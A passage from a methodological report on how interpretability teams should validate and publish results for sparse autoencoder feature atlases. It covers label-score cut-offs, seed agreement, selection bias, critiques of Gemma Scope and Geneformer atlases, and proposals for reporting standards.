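The 0.7316 weights all surviving combinations equally, so it isn't the probability that two real analysts would disagree. One of the four metrics supplies 52% of the combinations because the others more often found no circuit, and analysts may avoid many of the combinations. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reports a critic's similar objection that an analysis with 3.6 billion combinations overstated uncertainty because most of them were inferior. Mahale's use of published options partly answers this objection, but published options can still differ in quality. The result also comes from a single author, one small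 model and one task. Mahale had preregistered a replication on Pythia 160M but not yet run it.

### What carries over to dictionaries

The flip rate doesn't carry over, and neither does the tiny effect of the seed, which in Mahale's study only selected the prompts and had nothing to do with training an SAE.

The method does carry over to dictionaries, and so does the reason to expect a similar problem. Dictionary researchers also choose between several published metrics and use a cut-off to turn scores into a simple claim. Chanin found that different metrics ranked similar SAEs almost independently, with an average rank correlation of 0.08. Rankings from the same probing test were negatively correlated (−0.4) when it used one feature and when it used ten. For SAEs that differed a lot, the average correlation between metrics was 0.44, so a large difference is more likely to hold when the metric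 changes. Mahale's result on circuit size is also a reason to compare dictionaries at matched size and sparsity, as the seed studies already suggest.

The share of interpretable features is an example of a claim that depends on such choices. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 live features, and a team calls a feature interpretable if its label score reaches a cut-off. SAEBench tests each label on four passages that activate the feature and ten random ones. Another team might use seven of each. Let $h$ be the share of activating passages that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of the others that it wrongly accepts. If none of the random passages activates the feature, the expected scores are

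$$\text{SAEBench mix} = \frac{4h + 10(1 - f)}{14}, \qquad \text{equal mix} = \frac{h + (1 - f)}{2}$$

The features and their rates below are invented.

| Label | Features | $h$ | $f$ | SAEBench mix | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 400 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Too narrow | 300 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Too broad | 200 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Unrelated | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

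Taking these expected scores as the results, the same dictionary has four different shares of interpretable features.

| Cut-off | SAEBench mix | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 60% |

The 100% includes 100 features with labels that fit nothing, because a judge that rejects every passage is right about ten of 14. The problem also occurs in practice. Chanin gave an SAE random weights, matched its sparsity to that of a real SAE, and got an average label score of 0.694 from SAEBench's test. At a cut-off of 0.8, the totals differ by only ten percentage points, but the verdict changes for half the dictionary, because the narrow labels pass only with SAEBench's mix and the broad ones only with the equal mix.

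The share also depends on which features a team samples. It will be higher if the team samples frequently active features more often and those features have better labels. Publishers can avoid much of this dependence by releasing $h$, $f$ and the activation frequency for every feature, so readers can apply their own mix, cut-off and weighting.

### Citing a feature

A feature's index number is its position in one file, so it means nothing in a retrained dictionary. It isn't even unique within a release, since "Gemma Scope feature 4,117" could refer to a feature in any of more than 400 dictionaries. A usable citation includes

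- the model version, layer and position within the layer,
- the release and its date, the dictionary's size and sparsity, and a content hash of its weights,
- the index number,
- the label, its date and the model that wrote it, since a new label can replace the old one without any change to the feature.

Publishers can keep such citations valid by never overwriting a release. Neuronpedia lists SAEBench's December 2024 and January 2025 results separately, so readers can still find the data behind the absorption result that later reversed. A publisher who removes dead features should keep the original numbers of the rest, because renumbering them would make existing citations point to the wrong features.

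A paper should include a feature's encoder and decoder directions and a set of passages with the feature's activations, because even a complete citation doesn't help someone find the feature in another dictionary. A reader with a new dictionary for the same model and layer can then look for a feature with similar directions and compare when the two are active. If the original paper found that feature 4,117 makes the model write citations, the reader has to test that again on the matching feature. Directions from one model can't be compared directly with those from another, so across models only the passages are useful.

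Benchmarks have the same problem. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 features in every run instead of drawing new ones, the standard deviation of the average label score fell from 0.004 to 0.002 on one Gemma Scope dictionary. But index numbers can't identify the corresponding features in a different dictionary, and Chanin calls for selections that carry over between training runs. One option is to choose the features that respond most strongly to a fixed set of passages. This would miss any feature that those passages don't activate, so the benchmark should also report what share of each dictionary it covers.

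## Published validation and internal sanity checks

Suppose the publishers of feature 4,117 tell readers only that its label passed their test. The claim may be true, but readers can't check it, so the test is an internal sanity check. It can count as published validation if the publishers also release the test passages, the activations and the judge's answers. A reader can then see whether the passages include any Bible verses, and add some if they don't.

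Published validation and internal sanity checks differ in who has access to them, not in quality. A private test can be stricter than a public one, and a public test that the dictionary fails is still published validation. "Sanity check" causes some confusion because in paper titles it usually means a null control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, is a published test of a method.

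### What an outsider needs to see

To use someone else's check as evidence, a reader needs five things.

- The method, in enough detail to run it on another feature. "A language model scored the label" is too vague, since a judge that rejects every passage gets 0.71 on SAEBench's mix of passages.
- The sample, including how the team chose it. Templeton and colleagues scored four features of Claude 3 Sonnet in depth and explained that they had picked ones with straightforward interpretations. Nobody should read those scores as an average for the dictionary.
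- The pass criterion and when the team fixed it. A cut-off of 0.8 means less if the team chose it after seeing that most features scored 0.82.
- The failures. Jedryszek and Crook's 13.0% success rate for steering left out 115 of 300 features that had no valid label. Readers can work out the lower rate only because the paper gives that number.
- The version tested. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, date their technical paper 16 September, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced the release on 19 December. Nothing suggests that the dictionaries changed in between, but a content hash next to each score would settle it.

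The date the criterion was set is the easiest of these to leave out and the hardest to reconstruct. Preregistration, as in Mahale's study, establishes that date. Marking which analyses came later, as Li did for the layer rule, takes less work.

### What internal checks are good for

Templeton and colleagues describe an internal check in their list of author contributions. The team regularly trained a standard set of baseline SAEs, which served as controls for new experiments and helped them catch changes that had accidentally made training worse. Such a check has to be quick and frequent so that researchers learn within a day if, for example, a library update has broken the training code, and publishing a write-up of each run would not be useful to anyone.

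Teams also use internal checks to choose settings. Templeton and colleagues tried a narrow range of learning rates and kept the one with the lowest loss. Lieberum and colleagues tried different values of a setting that controls how Gemma Scope's activation thresholds are trained. When the value was too high, the dictionaries were sparse but reconstructed poorly, and when it was too low, the thresholds didn't train at all. They compared runs across several layers, found a good compromise, and used it for the whole release.

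Teams don't need to publish any of this. A problem arises when a team uses a check to choose a dictionary and then presents the same result as evidence that the dictionary is good.

### The best of ten configurations

Suppose a team trains ten SAEs with different settings and gives each a quick label test on 40 random features. Suppose also that the settings make no difference, and all ten would average 0.80 if the team scored every feature. On one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin found that the average label score of 1,000 random features had a standard deviation of 0.004. With 40 features, it would be roughly

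$$0.004 \times \sqrt{1000/40} \approx 0.02$$

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of ten results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best configuration will therefore score about $0.80 + 1.54 \times 0.02 \approx 0.83$. If the team publishes only that figure, readers will think the dictionary is better than it is, even though the team ran every test correctly.

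A pass mark solves this only if it is adjusted for the number of attempts. With a pass mark of 0.83, each configuration has about a 7% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of the ten passes is $1 - 0.933^{10}$, or about 50%.

Usually some settings really are better. Suppose the true averages of the ten configurations also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.028. On average, the winner's measured score is 0.844 and its true score is 0.822, so half of its lead over the average configuration is luck. The team was right to choose it but would be wrong to report 0.844 as its score.

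The correction takes little work. The team can rescore the winning configuration on features and passages that weren't used to choose it, and report that score with the number of configurations tried. Wang and colleagues took the same precaution with steering strengths. Testing more features also helps. With 1,000 features per configuration, the winning score in the first example would be only about 0.006 too high.

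Readers can't make this correction themselves because they don't know how many configurations the team tried. When they do know, a selected result can still be useful. For example, Song and colleagues report 0.82 for seed agreement and say how they selected it. Picking the best checkpoint or layer, or the most favorable metric, inflates a result in the same way as picking the best configuration.

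### Hard cases

Some checks are published only in part, often as a result without data. Templeton and colleagues mention that another sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, improved their proxy metrics but made the features less interpretable, for unknown reasons. This is useful to know because it suggests that the usual statistics can be misleading about interpretability. But they give no scores or sample size, so a reader can't tell how large the effect was. Others could treat this disclosed internal check as a good reason to run the experiment, but not as a substitute for it.

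**A check on one layer, cited for all.** Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, released atlases of two models trained on gene activity in single cells, Geneformer and scGPT. Together they contain 107,052 live features from 30 layers. The models read a cell as a list of genes, much as a language model reads a list of tokens. Kendiukhov annotated each feature by comparing the 20 genes that activate it most with biological databases. To test whether the features do what their annotations suggest, he set one feature at a time to zero and measured

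$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\text{mean output change at genes that fit the annotation}|}{|\text{mean output change at all other genes}|}$$

The abstract names both models and gives a median specificity of 2.36 for "features", but that median comes only from 50 richly annotated features at layer 11 of Geneformer. The same test at layer 7 of scGPT gave a median of 0.98, and none of the 50 features exceeded 2. Kendiukhov attributes the difference to the input. The original expression values had not been saved, so he ran the scGPT test with every gene set to 1. He may be right, but the test would have to be repeated with real values to find out, and the scGPT atlas so far has no successful causal test.

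The body of the paper reports all of this, so it is published validation, but only for those 50 features. Even for them, the results do not clearly meet the paper's criterion that a majority should exceed 2. Thirty of the 50 did, but the 95% interval for that share runs from 46% to 72%. The test also needs a null control, because the annotations come from the genes on which a feature is most active, and removing a feature has its most direct effect where it is active. Some excess at the annotated genes is therefore likely whatever the feature means.

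**Training statistics offered as validation.** Kendiukhov compared the features with the 50 main axes of variation in each layer's activations, found by singular value decomposition (SVD). He calls a feature invisible to SVD if its decoder direction has a cosine of at most 0.7 with all 50 axes. By this definition, 99.8% of Geneformer's features are invisible, which he takes as confirmation that the model uses superposition on a massive scale.

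Random directions would score even higher than 99.8%. Among 4,608 random directions in Geneformer's 1,152 dimensions, the highest cosine with any of the 50 axes would be about 0.15, so all of them would count as invisible. The 99.8% figure correctly describes the dictionary, but readers can't use it to tell a good dictionary from a random one.

Kendiukhov also counts all 82,525 of Geneformer's live features as biological concepts and divides by the model's 1,152 dimensions to get a compression ratio of more than 70. But 82,525 is the total for 18 layers, each with its own 1,152 dimensions. Within a layer the ratio is at most 4, because Kendiukhov chose before training to make each dictionary four times the size of its layer. Only 52% of the features have a significant annotation, which is not enough evidence to call all of them biological concepts. The annotations are better evidence than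 either ratio, although a control with random directions would show how many of them arise without learned features.

Kendiukhov ends with a scorecard of five success criteria. The most important was that at least 30% of transcription factors (proteins that control the activity of other genes) should produce a specific response, meaning that when experimenters reduced a factor's activity, the features that changed matched its known targets. Only 3 of 48 factors (6.2%) did. Kendiukhov marks the criterion as not met and makes this failure the paper's central finding, which is how published validation should work.

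Two other rows are less clear. One set a target of at least 10% of unannotated features falling into clusters. The result column lists 95% to 98.5%, but that is the share belonging to modules, which are large groups of features that tend to be active together. Only 2% to 3% formed clusters of their own. Kendiukhov notes the difference, marks the row as partly met and concedes that module membership may be nearly unavoidable when 6 to 12 modules cover almost every feature.

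The other row has a target of 50% for tracking features across layers, and Kendiukhov marks it as exceeded. His evidence is that 97% to 99.8% of features have at least one strong statistical association with a feature in a later layer. Two features that respond to the same gene could be associated this way even if the layers between them did nothing. When he matched decoder directions instead, only 2% to 3% of features had a counterpart in the next layer. The paper gives no date for the targets, so readers can't tell which measure he had in mind when he set them. But they can see both results, which they couldn't do if they had only an internal scorecard that listed "exceeded".

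Suppose a company announces that 90% of a model's features have one main meaning, after a language model judged 100 of them, and promises the details later. If the sample was random, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 83% to 94%. The judge's errors could matter more. Suppose it accepts 95% of the features that do have one main meaning. A result of 90% then implies a true share of 89% if the judge also accepts half of the features that don't, but only 67% if it accepts 80% of them. A judge that sees only the passages that activate a feature most strongly could easily be that lenient, because a language model can find a theme in most sets of passages.

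The announcement becomes published validation once the company releases the sample and the judge's instructions, answers, and error rate on features whose status people have independently established. Until then, anyone who cites the figure should call it preliminary. If the company changes the instructions, it should publish the results under both versions. Otherwise, readers won't know whether the figure changed because of the features or because of the definition of "one main meaning".

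### What four releases report

The table compares the public record of four releases, based on their own documents. If a check is marked "Not found", the team may still have run it privately or reported it elsewhere.

| Release | Seed agreement | Label checks | Null controls | Causal tests | Weights and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries (2024), Templeton and colleagues | Not found | Rubric scores for four chosen features; 100 random features compared with 100 random neurons | Not found | Steering and ablation of selected features | Not found |
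| Gemma Scope (2024), Lieberum and colleagues | Not found | Human ratings and simulation scores from an earlier study, for three layers of the 9B model | Not found | Prediction loss with the reconstruction in place; single features not found | Weights and a tutorial |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025), McDougall and colleagues | No figure found, but some variants include extra seeds | Detection scores from a language model | Not found | Prediction loss with the reconstruction in place; influence graphs for one prompt | Weights and a training notebook |
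| Geneformer and scGPT atlases (2026), Kendiukhov | Not found | Top 20 genes compared with five biological databases | Permutation test for links between features; randomised model not found | Ablation of 50 features at one layer of each model; gene knockdowns in Geneformer | Weights, code and feature catalogues |

The columns for seed agreement and null controls have the fewest entries. Templeton and colleagues compared their features with neurons, the obvious alternative, and found the features significantly more interpretable. This comparison is a useful baseline but not a null control, because neurons in a trained model also carry information. It doesn't show that a dictionary for an untrained model would score worse.

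The lack of seed comparisons also affects some of the scientific conclusions. Kendiukhov infers from the 2% to 3% match between adjacent layers that features are specific to their layer, and that the model rebuilds its biological content at every step. This would follow if two dictionaries trained on the same layer with different seeds shared many more features than that, but they might not. Jedryszek and Crook's unpenalised TopK dictionaries for Pythia 70M shared fewer than 2% of their features across seeds, although their matching rule was stricter because it also compared encoders. Training one more SAE on a single Geneformer layer with a different seed would show how much of the mismatch comes from the model and how much from SAE training.

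A similar problem affects Kendiukhov's explanation for the failed test on transcription factors. The first dictionaries were trained on cells from a single cell line, so he trained new ones that also included immune, kidney and lung cells. The number of factors with a specific response rose from three to five out of 48. He concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer, not the dictionaries. But the five factors were all different from the original three, which he attributes to chance. The new dictionaries also kept the same design and size, so the control rules out only one possible fault in the dictionaries.

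For Gemma Scope 2, the two missing columns could change how a reader uses the label scores. McDougall and colleagues found that, in dictionaries for the 1-billion-parameter model, features that were active less often had slightly better label scores. Song and colleagues found that, in other models, rare features were the least consistent across seeds. Someone who picks features by label score alone may therefore favour those least likely to reappear in a second run.

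The label evidence for the first Gemma Scope covers only part of the release, as Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge. They reproduce ratings of dictionaries with 131,000 features at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, and find little difference between JumpReLU, TopK and gated designs. The release contains more than 30 million features, counting overlaps, at every layer of two models. It would be a mistake to cite the ratings as evidence about a feature in layer 5 of the 2B model, because they don't cover that layer or model.

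Their other measurements are much broader and show weaknesses too. They report how much worse the model's predictions get on different kinds of text when a reconstruction replaces the activations. The dictionaries did best on mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages, possibly because the training text was mostly English. Anyone studying a French feature therefore has a reason to be careful even before running their own tests.

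### What outsiders can add

The last column of the table matters more than the number of checks in the others, because released weights let other people run the missing checks. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found feature absorption in Gemma Scope's dictionaries, and Puri and colleagues measured how faithful Gemma Scope's labels are to the model's outputs. Neither team needed Google's permission or its internal results. Lieberum and colleagues invited this kind of work in their list of open problems, which includes whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model and how robust claims about interpretability are.

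Readers of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper can do less because they don't have the model. They can only open a feature's page and look through its strongest activations and a larger random sample, which may be enough to find a counterexample to the label. Templeton and colleagues also withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots, for safety and competitive reasons.

Some checks need more than the published weights. A test of seed agreement needs a second dictionary, trained from a different seed. Gemma Scope as a whole took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. A single dictionary took far less compute, but was still trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained additional seeds for four layers of each Gemma 3 model, at one combination of dictionary size and sparsity, so an outsider could compute an agreement score for those layers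 without training anything. Google DeepMind also links to a notebook for training JumpReLU SAEs, which would help anyone who needs a seed at another layer.

### One seed for all of Gemma Scope

A detail about the first Gemma Scope shows how much can depend on information that a team doesn't publish. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between dictionaries for adjacent layers of Gemma 2, and reported positive results. If a feature at layer 12 has a close match at layer 13, the natural interpretation is that the model carries the same concept from one layer to the next.

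Paulo and Belrose then learned from DeepMind's interpretability team, in personal communication, that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They reported this in their 2025 preprint and concluded that the cross-layer result probably depends on it. In their report on Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues describe the starting weights in detail but do not mention the seed. The decoder directions begin as random vectors of length one, and the encoder begins as a transposed copy of the decoder.

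A shared seed can produce matches in two ways. One is that the features keep part of their starting direction. If two dictionaries have the same shape, entry 4,117 starts with the same direction in both. Suppose that after training each version has a cosine $c$ with that start, and that whatever training added is unrelated between the two. The cosine between them is then

$$\cos(d_{12}, d_{13}) = c \times c = c^2$$

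With $c = 0.85$, it is 0.72, which passes the usual threshold of 0.7 even though the two layers have contributed nothing in common. It isn't known how close Gemma Scope's features stayed to their starting points, so this is only a possibility.

The features can also move a long way and still match. Each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it, so the activations at adjacent layers are similar. If the training loss has many local optima, as Paulo and Belrose suggest, two runs that start in the same place on similar data are more likely to reach similar optima. However, Lieberum and colleagues mention that runs at different speeds did not necessarily see the same data in the same order, so training was not identical.

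Balagansky and colleagues' matches are still real matches between the released dictionaries, and someone who wants to follow a feature through those files can use them. The doubtful step is from the dictionaries to the model. To test it, a team would compare three figures:

1. agreement between adjacent layers with the same seed,
2. agreement between adjacent layers with different seeds,
3. agreement within one layer with different seeds.

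If changing the seed barely lowers the agreement between adjacent layers, the original interpretation holds up. If agreement falls sharply, much of it came from the shared initialization. The third figure is a rough upper limit, because adjacent layers probably won't agree better than two runs on the same layer. Gemma Scope 2 may allow part of this test without new training. For example, an extra-seed dictionary for layer 12 could be compared with the standard dictionary for layer 13 if the two have the same size and sparsity.

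The statement about the seed is itself reported without data, but one could check it with the released weights. The test is to take the cosine between each entry in one dictionary and the entry with the same number in another, average the cosines, and repeat with the numbers shuffled. If the dictionaries started from the same directions and kept even a trace of them, the unshuffled average would be higher. A difference of 0.001 would be detectable, because the cosine between two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B has a standard deviation of about 0.021, which falls to about 0.00016 when averaged over a dictionary's 16,384 entries.

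Gemma Scope includes more than 2,000 dictionaries, with several for each layer at different sparsity levels. Because the dictionaries share a seed, the publishers of feature 4,117 could find matches in four of them and still not know whether training with a new seed would produce the feature.

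## Should validation results be published?

The case for publishing validation results has four premises: other people rely on feature atlases, they can't judge an atlas's reliability by browsing it, the checks take little effort compared with the work that depends on them, and the results let users discard weak features. If all four are true, teams should release their validation results along with their atlases. Several position papers debate parts of this argument. Arguments below without a named source are this report's own analysis.

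### Exploration without certificates

People already use features to steer models, remove knowledge from them and reduce their biases. Song and colleagues point out that these uses all depend on the chosen feature being well defined. They add that unstable features waste labour because someone has to find and label them again after every training run.

One objection is that researchers who use an atlas only to look for ideas don't need published validation results. Song and colleagues report this view, and the worry that too much attention to stability could stifle exploratory work. They accept a single run for a first look, but want claims about causes or safety to be backed by measured stability. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) answer two related objections, that the field is too young for standards and that its methods change too fast.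 They propose minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge, and expect general techniques such as steering to outlast particular tools.

The objection is a good reason not to require a full set of checks before every release, but it doesn't justify withholding results that exist or leaving readers to guess whether there are any. A team loses nothing by publishing an exploratory atlas with the words "labels untested". The warning belongs on every feature's page, because someone who searches for "legal citations" will reach feature 4,117 without seeing the front page, and may then cite the label in a paper.

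### Success on a task

The passages shown on an atlas page are weak evidence for the feature's label. *Case Study*, an undated web page that assesses SAE features against criteria of "mechanistic validity", calls this evidence circular because the label comes from the same passages. Full papers can mislead expert readers too. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study found both partly correct, but their different methods had made them impossible to compare. This is one example and doesn't involve a dictionary, but the reviewers had far more information than the twenty highlighted passages on an atlas page.

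Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that successful steering shows that a feature affects behaviour, but not that it is a basic unit of the model. They cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. A practical researcher may reply that the only test that matters is whether the feature works, for example whether amplifying feature 4,117 produces legal citations. Lan and colleagues respond that someone still has to define "works" and check that the test resembles real use.

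The practical researcher is right about one user with one task. Someone who only wants citations in the output has no use for a seed-agreement score. But that user first had to choose a feature out of 16,384, and success at producing citations won't help the next user, who wants to detect them. The objection is about which results to publish. Barez and colleagues suggest a task that publishers could run themselves, in which people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with and without the explanation. If they are right 70% of the time with an atlas's labels and 62% without, the labels improve their accuracy by eight percentage points.

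### The cost of extra seeds

Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability methods on five dimensions (listed below under the proposals) and admit that doing so is expensive, perhaps prohibitively so for large studies. They give no figures, but some are easy to estimate. At the prices that Paulo and colleagues reported in 2024, detection and fuzzing scores for all 16,384 features of a dictionary would cost about $210 together. Extra training runs cost much more. If a release has $c$ dictionaries at each of $L$ layers, and the team trains $e$ extra seeds of one dictionary at each of $s$ layers, the extra training is roughly

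$$\frac{e \times s}{L \times c}$$

of the original amount, assuming that every dictionary costs the same. For a 26-layer model with one dictionary per layer, two extra seeds everywhere would add 200%. Two extra seeds at only four layers would add 31%. If the release has ten dictionaries per layer, at different sizes and sparsities, the same eight runs add 3%.

Gemma Scope 2 follows this pattern, with extra seeds at four layers of each model. The saving leaves agreement at the other layers unknown. Paulo and Belrose found lower agreement in early layers and in the last one, so a team that tests only middle layers will probably overestimate agreement across the whole model.

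Whether the checks are worth the resources also depends on who would otherwise run them. If 20 teams each train a second dictionary before relying on an atlas, they do 20 training runs when one by the publisher could have served them all. For a student who trains one dictionary for a small project, though, a second seed doubles the training compute and may benefit nobody else. The student can reasonably publish the label checks, which take few resources, and state that the dictionary was trained only once.

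### Misleading scores and gaming

Publishing a score can do harm if users trust it too much. Someone who keeps only the features with high label scores may keep many that an untrained network would also have produced. Lan and colleagues recommend comparing features with random or null models for this reason. Even an uninformative score is useful when published with this comparison, because readers learn not to select features by that score.

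Gaming is harder to prevent. Mahale cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that researchers can raise two common measures of explanation quality without changing either the model's predictions or the explanations. Something similar is possible with seed agreement, because rare features lower the average. The table gives the full breakdown for Song and colleagues' TopK dictionary for Pythia 160M:

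| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean cosine with matched feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The average over these features is 0.83. A publisher could raise it to 0.85 by deleting the two rarest groups, 16% of the features, but this would improve none of the features and would make the atlas less useful for studying unusual behaviour. Song and colleagues want teams to report agreement by frequency, and readers of such a table would notice that the rare groups were missing.

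Secret test passages would also make gaming harder, but then outsiders couldn't inspect the test. A compromise is to keep the passages secret until the team has scored a release, then publish them and draw new ones for the next release.

Some critics expect authors to treat validation requirements as a formality. Lin and Liu concede that authors could fill a required section with boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for assumptions that could turn out false. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and want standards to be one consideration among several. Both remedies depend on reviewers having time to read closely.

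### Closed models

Song and colleagues consider seed agreement especially valuable when a company is unwilling to release its model, activations or training text. If outsiders can't look at the data, it helps them to know that a feature appeared in several runs, which makes it less likely to be an accident of one run. They still have to trust the company's figure, and seed agreement wouldn't reveal a defect shared by all the runs.

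Companies can publish only part of their validation results. Each feature's page can show the number of runs with a match, the label test results and the measured effect on the output. These scores reveal little about how the model works beyond what the atlas already shows. Companies can also publish summary results, with sample sizes, pass marks and counts of failures but no passages. Readers could then check the arithmetic but not the judgements behind it.

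Outside reviewers with access could check the judgements. The company would first post a content hash of the dictionary and its labels, so that it couldn't change them later unnoticed. The reviewers would then pick features using a random number that neither side controls, run the tests, and publish every result without the company's approval. If 60 of 100 sampled features passed, about 50% to 70% of the whole dictionary would pass, ignoring errors by the judge.

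Data on ordinary AI benchmarks suggest that outside results would add information to the developer's own. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined over 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Many of these differences may come from test settings rather than errors or bias, but a reader who had only the developer's figure wouldn't know how much the settings mattered.

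### Proposals for reporting

The existing proposals largely agree on what to report. Song and colleagues ask researchers to report consistency scores routinely alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Lan and colleagues ask for several SAE seeds, null baselines, random samples in place of chosen examples, negative results, and checks for cases that a feature misses because of absorption. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating explanations: whether importance scores match measured effects, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. Their protocol starts with success criteria and baselines, including random directions and single neurons, and ends with a report of the results on every dimension, favourable or not. The last two proposals aren't independent, since Michael Lan, Narmeen Oozeer and Fazl Barez co-wrote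 both papers.

Mahale preregistered his analysis plan and kept an append-only log of departures from it. For each departure, he recorded the date and whether he had already seen the affected result. A dictionary team could keep a similar log as a text file in a public repository.

Lin and Liu are concerned with how papers word their claims. A paper that claims a cause should state the conditions under which its evidence supports that claim, which they call identification assumptions. They propose five requirements for the submission checklists of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the main machine-learning conferences:

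1. state in the abstract whether the claim is causal,
2. name the strategy that supports it,
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section,
4. test each core assumption, or say what result would count against it,
5. explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

Researchers might assume that ablating feature 4,117 removes only information about citations. If the ablation also removes information about brackets, worse citations don't show that the model was using a citation feature.

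To show the need for this, Lin and Liu searched the text of ten interpretability papers and found no section on identification assumptions in any of them. They report the same for a larger set of 30, but the coders saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details of those papers, which can't show that a section is missing from the body. The ten papers are better evidence, but Lin and Liu chose them deliberately, so the sample doesn't establish how common the omission is.

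*Case Study* offers a vocabulary for graded claims. It applies criteria from five fields, including measurement theory and pharmacology, and places typical SAE features between "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive", its two lowest levels. A low level means that the evidence for a feature is thin, though the feature may still be correct. Some of the paper's entries look out of date. For example, it treats agreement across seeds as not yet systematically measured, although Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs to measure it. Its list of neglected tests is still useful, especially the tests of whether a "deception" feature stays inactive on sarcasm and fiction, and whether steering it changes anything besides deception.

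Teams also need somewhere to publish the results. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could attach replications, failed attempts and criticisms to a claim at any time. They have not yet recruited users, and they acknowledge that checking other people's work brings little prestige. Reuel and colleagues have a working tool for AI benchmarks that fills in records automatically from existing sources, because forms that people must complete by hand have not been widely adopted. The tool marks whether the developer or a third party produced each result, and it shows researchers and policy readers different views of the same record.

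An atlas could copy this design. The evaluation script would fill in the scores and record the release, layer, dictionary and feature for each, and readers could see what was missing from a blank next to "extra seeds". But people often leave fields blank when they are allowed to. In the benchmark records, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic field needed to reproduce them, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers had filled in none of the reproducibility fields and the outsiders had filled in 16.6%.

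### What regulators ask for

Some regulations require explanations of AI systems without naming a method. Lan and colleagues cite Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, under which a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. They also cite a 2023 circular from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, under which a lender that refuses credit because of someone's spending has to identify the specific behaviour. A company might meet either requirement without a feature dictionary.

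If a company does submit interpretability evidence, a regulator needs some way to judge it. Annex IV of the AI Act covers the technical documentation for high-risk systems, which includes "the general logic of the AI system". Mahale proposes a rule for such filings. Let $\pi^*$ be the share of defensible analyses that produce the most common statement. The evidence is fit to file at tolerance $\alpha$ if

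$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

Suppose 17 of 20 reasonable analyses describe feature 4,117 as a feature for legal citations. Then $\pi^*$ is 0.85, so the description passes at a tolerance of 0.20 and fails at 0.10. In Mahale's own study of circuits, the share was 0.41. The rule is one researcher's proposal. It measures agreement, so a wrong description would pass if all 20 analyses made the same mistake.

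### Which checks for which use

No single set of checks suits every reader. The table matches them to four common uses.

| Use | Checks that matter most | Checks that matter less |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing for ideas | A label score beside its null result; random activating passages as well as the strongest | Seed agreement, ablation |
| Citing a feature as a finding | Matches in other seeds; label tests on new passages and near misses; a randomised model, if the claim is that training produced the feature | Steering, unless the finding concerns behaviour |
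| Editing a model | Ablation and moderate steering with the exact files; effects on related and unrelated tasks | Seed agreement |
| Supporting a safety claim | All of the above; the rate of missed cases; pass marks fixed in advance; a repeat by outsiders | None |

Seed agreement matters less for editing because an edit uses one particular dictionary. If removing feature 4,117 has the right effect, it doesn't matter that another run would have divided the concept differently.

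Side effects matter a great deal. *Case Study* sets out a grid with three interventions (ablating a feature, amplifying it, ablating a neighbouring one) and three kinds of task (the labelled one, a related one, an unrelated one). Even for the best-studied features, it finds results for only two of the nine cells, both on the labelled task. Barez and colleagues give a formula that summarises such a grid. If $s(B)$ is the effect of an intervention on behaviour $B$, then

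$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(B')|}$$

where the sum covers the target behaviour and a set of others. Suppose ablating feature 4,117 lowers accuracy by 12 points on citations, 3 on case names and 1 on arithmetic. The specificity is 12/16 = 0.75. Without the case names it would be 12/13 = 0.92, so a publisher has to list the comparison tasks and include close relatives of the target.

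A safety claim often depends on what a feature misses. If a feature meant to detect deception is active on all 300 test cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, because a feature with that miss rate would be active on all 300 about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). This bound holds only if the test cases resemble the deception that occurs in use, including any exceptions that absorption has created.

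### A worked validation statement

The statement below is for the invented atlas that contains feature 4,117. All its numbers are invented too.

| Item | Statement | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Release 1.0, layer 12 of a 26-layer model. 16,384 features, of which 384 were inactive on 10 million tokens. Content hashes for weights and labels. | The results apply to these files, not to layer 13 or to later labels. |
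| Plan | Six configurations tried, one chosen for its reconstruction. Tests and pass marks posted before scoring on new text. No later changes. | If the dates are right, nobody moved a pass mark to fit a result. |
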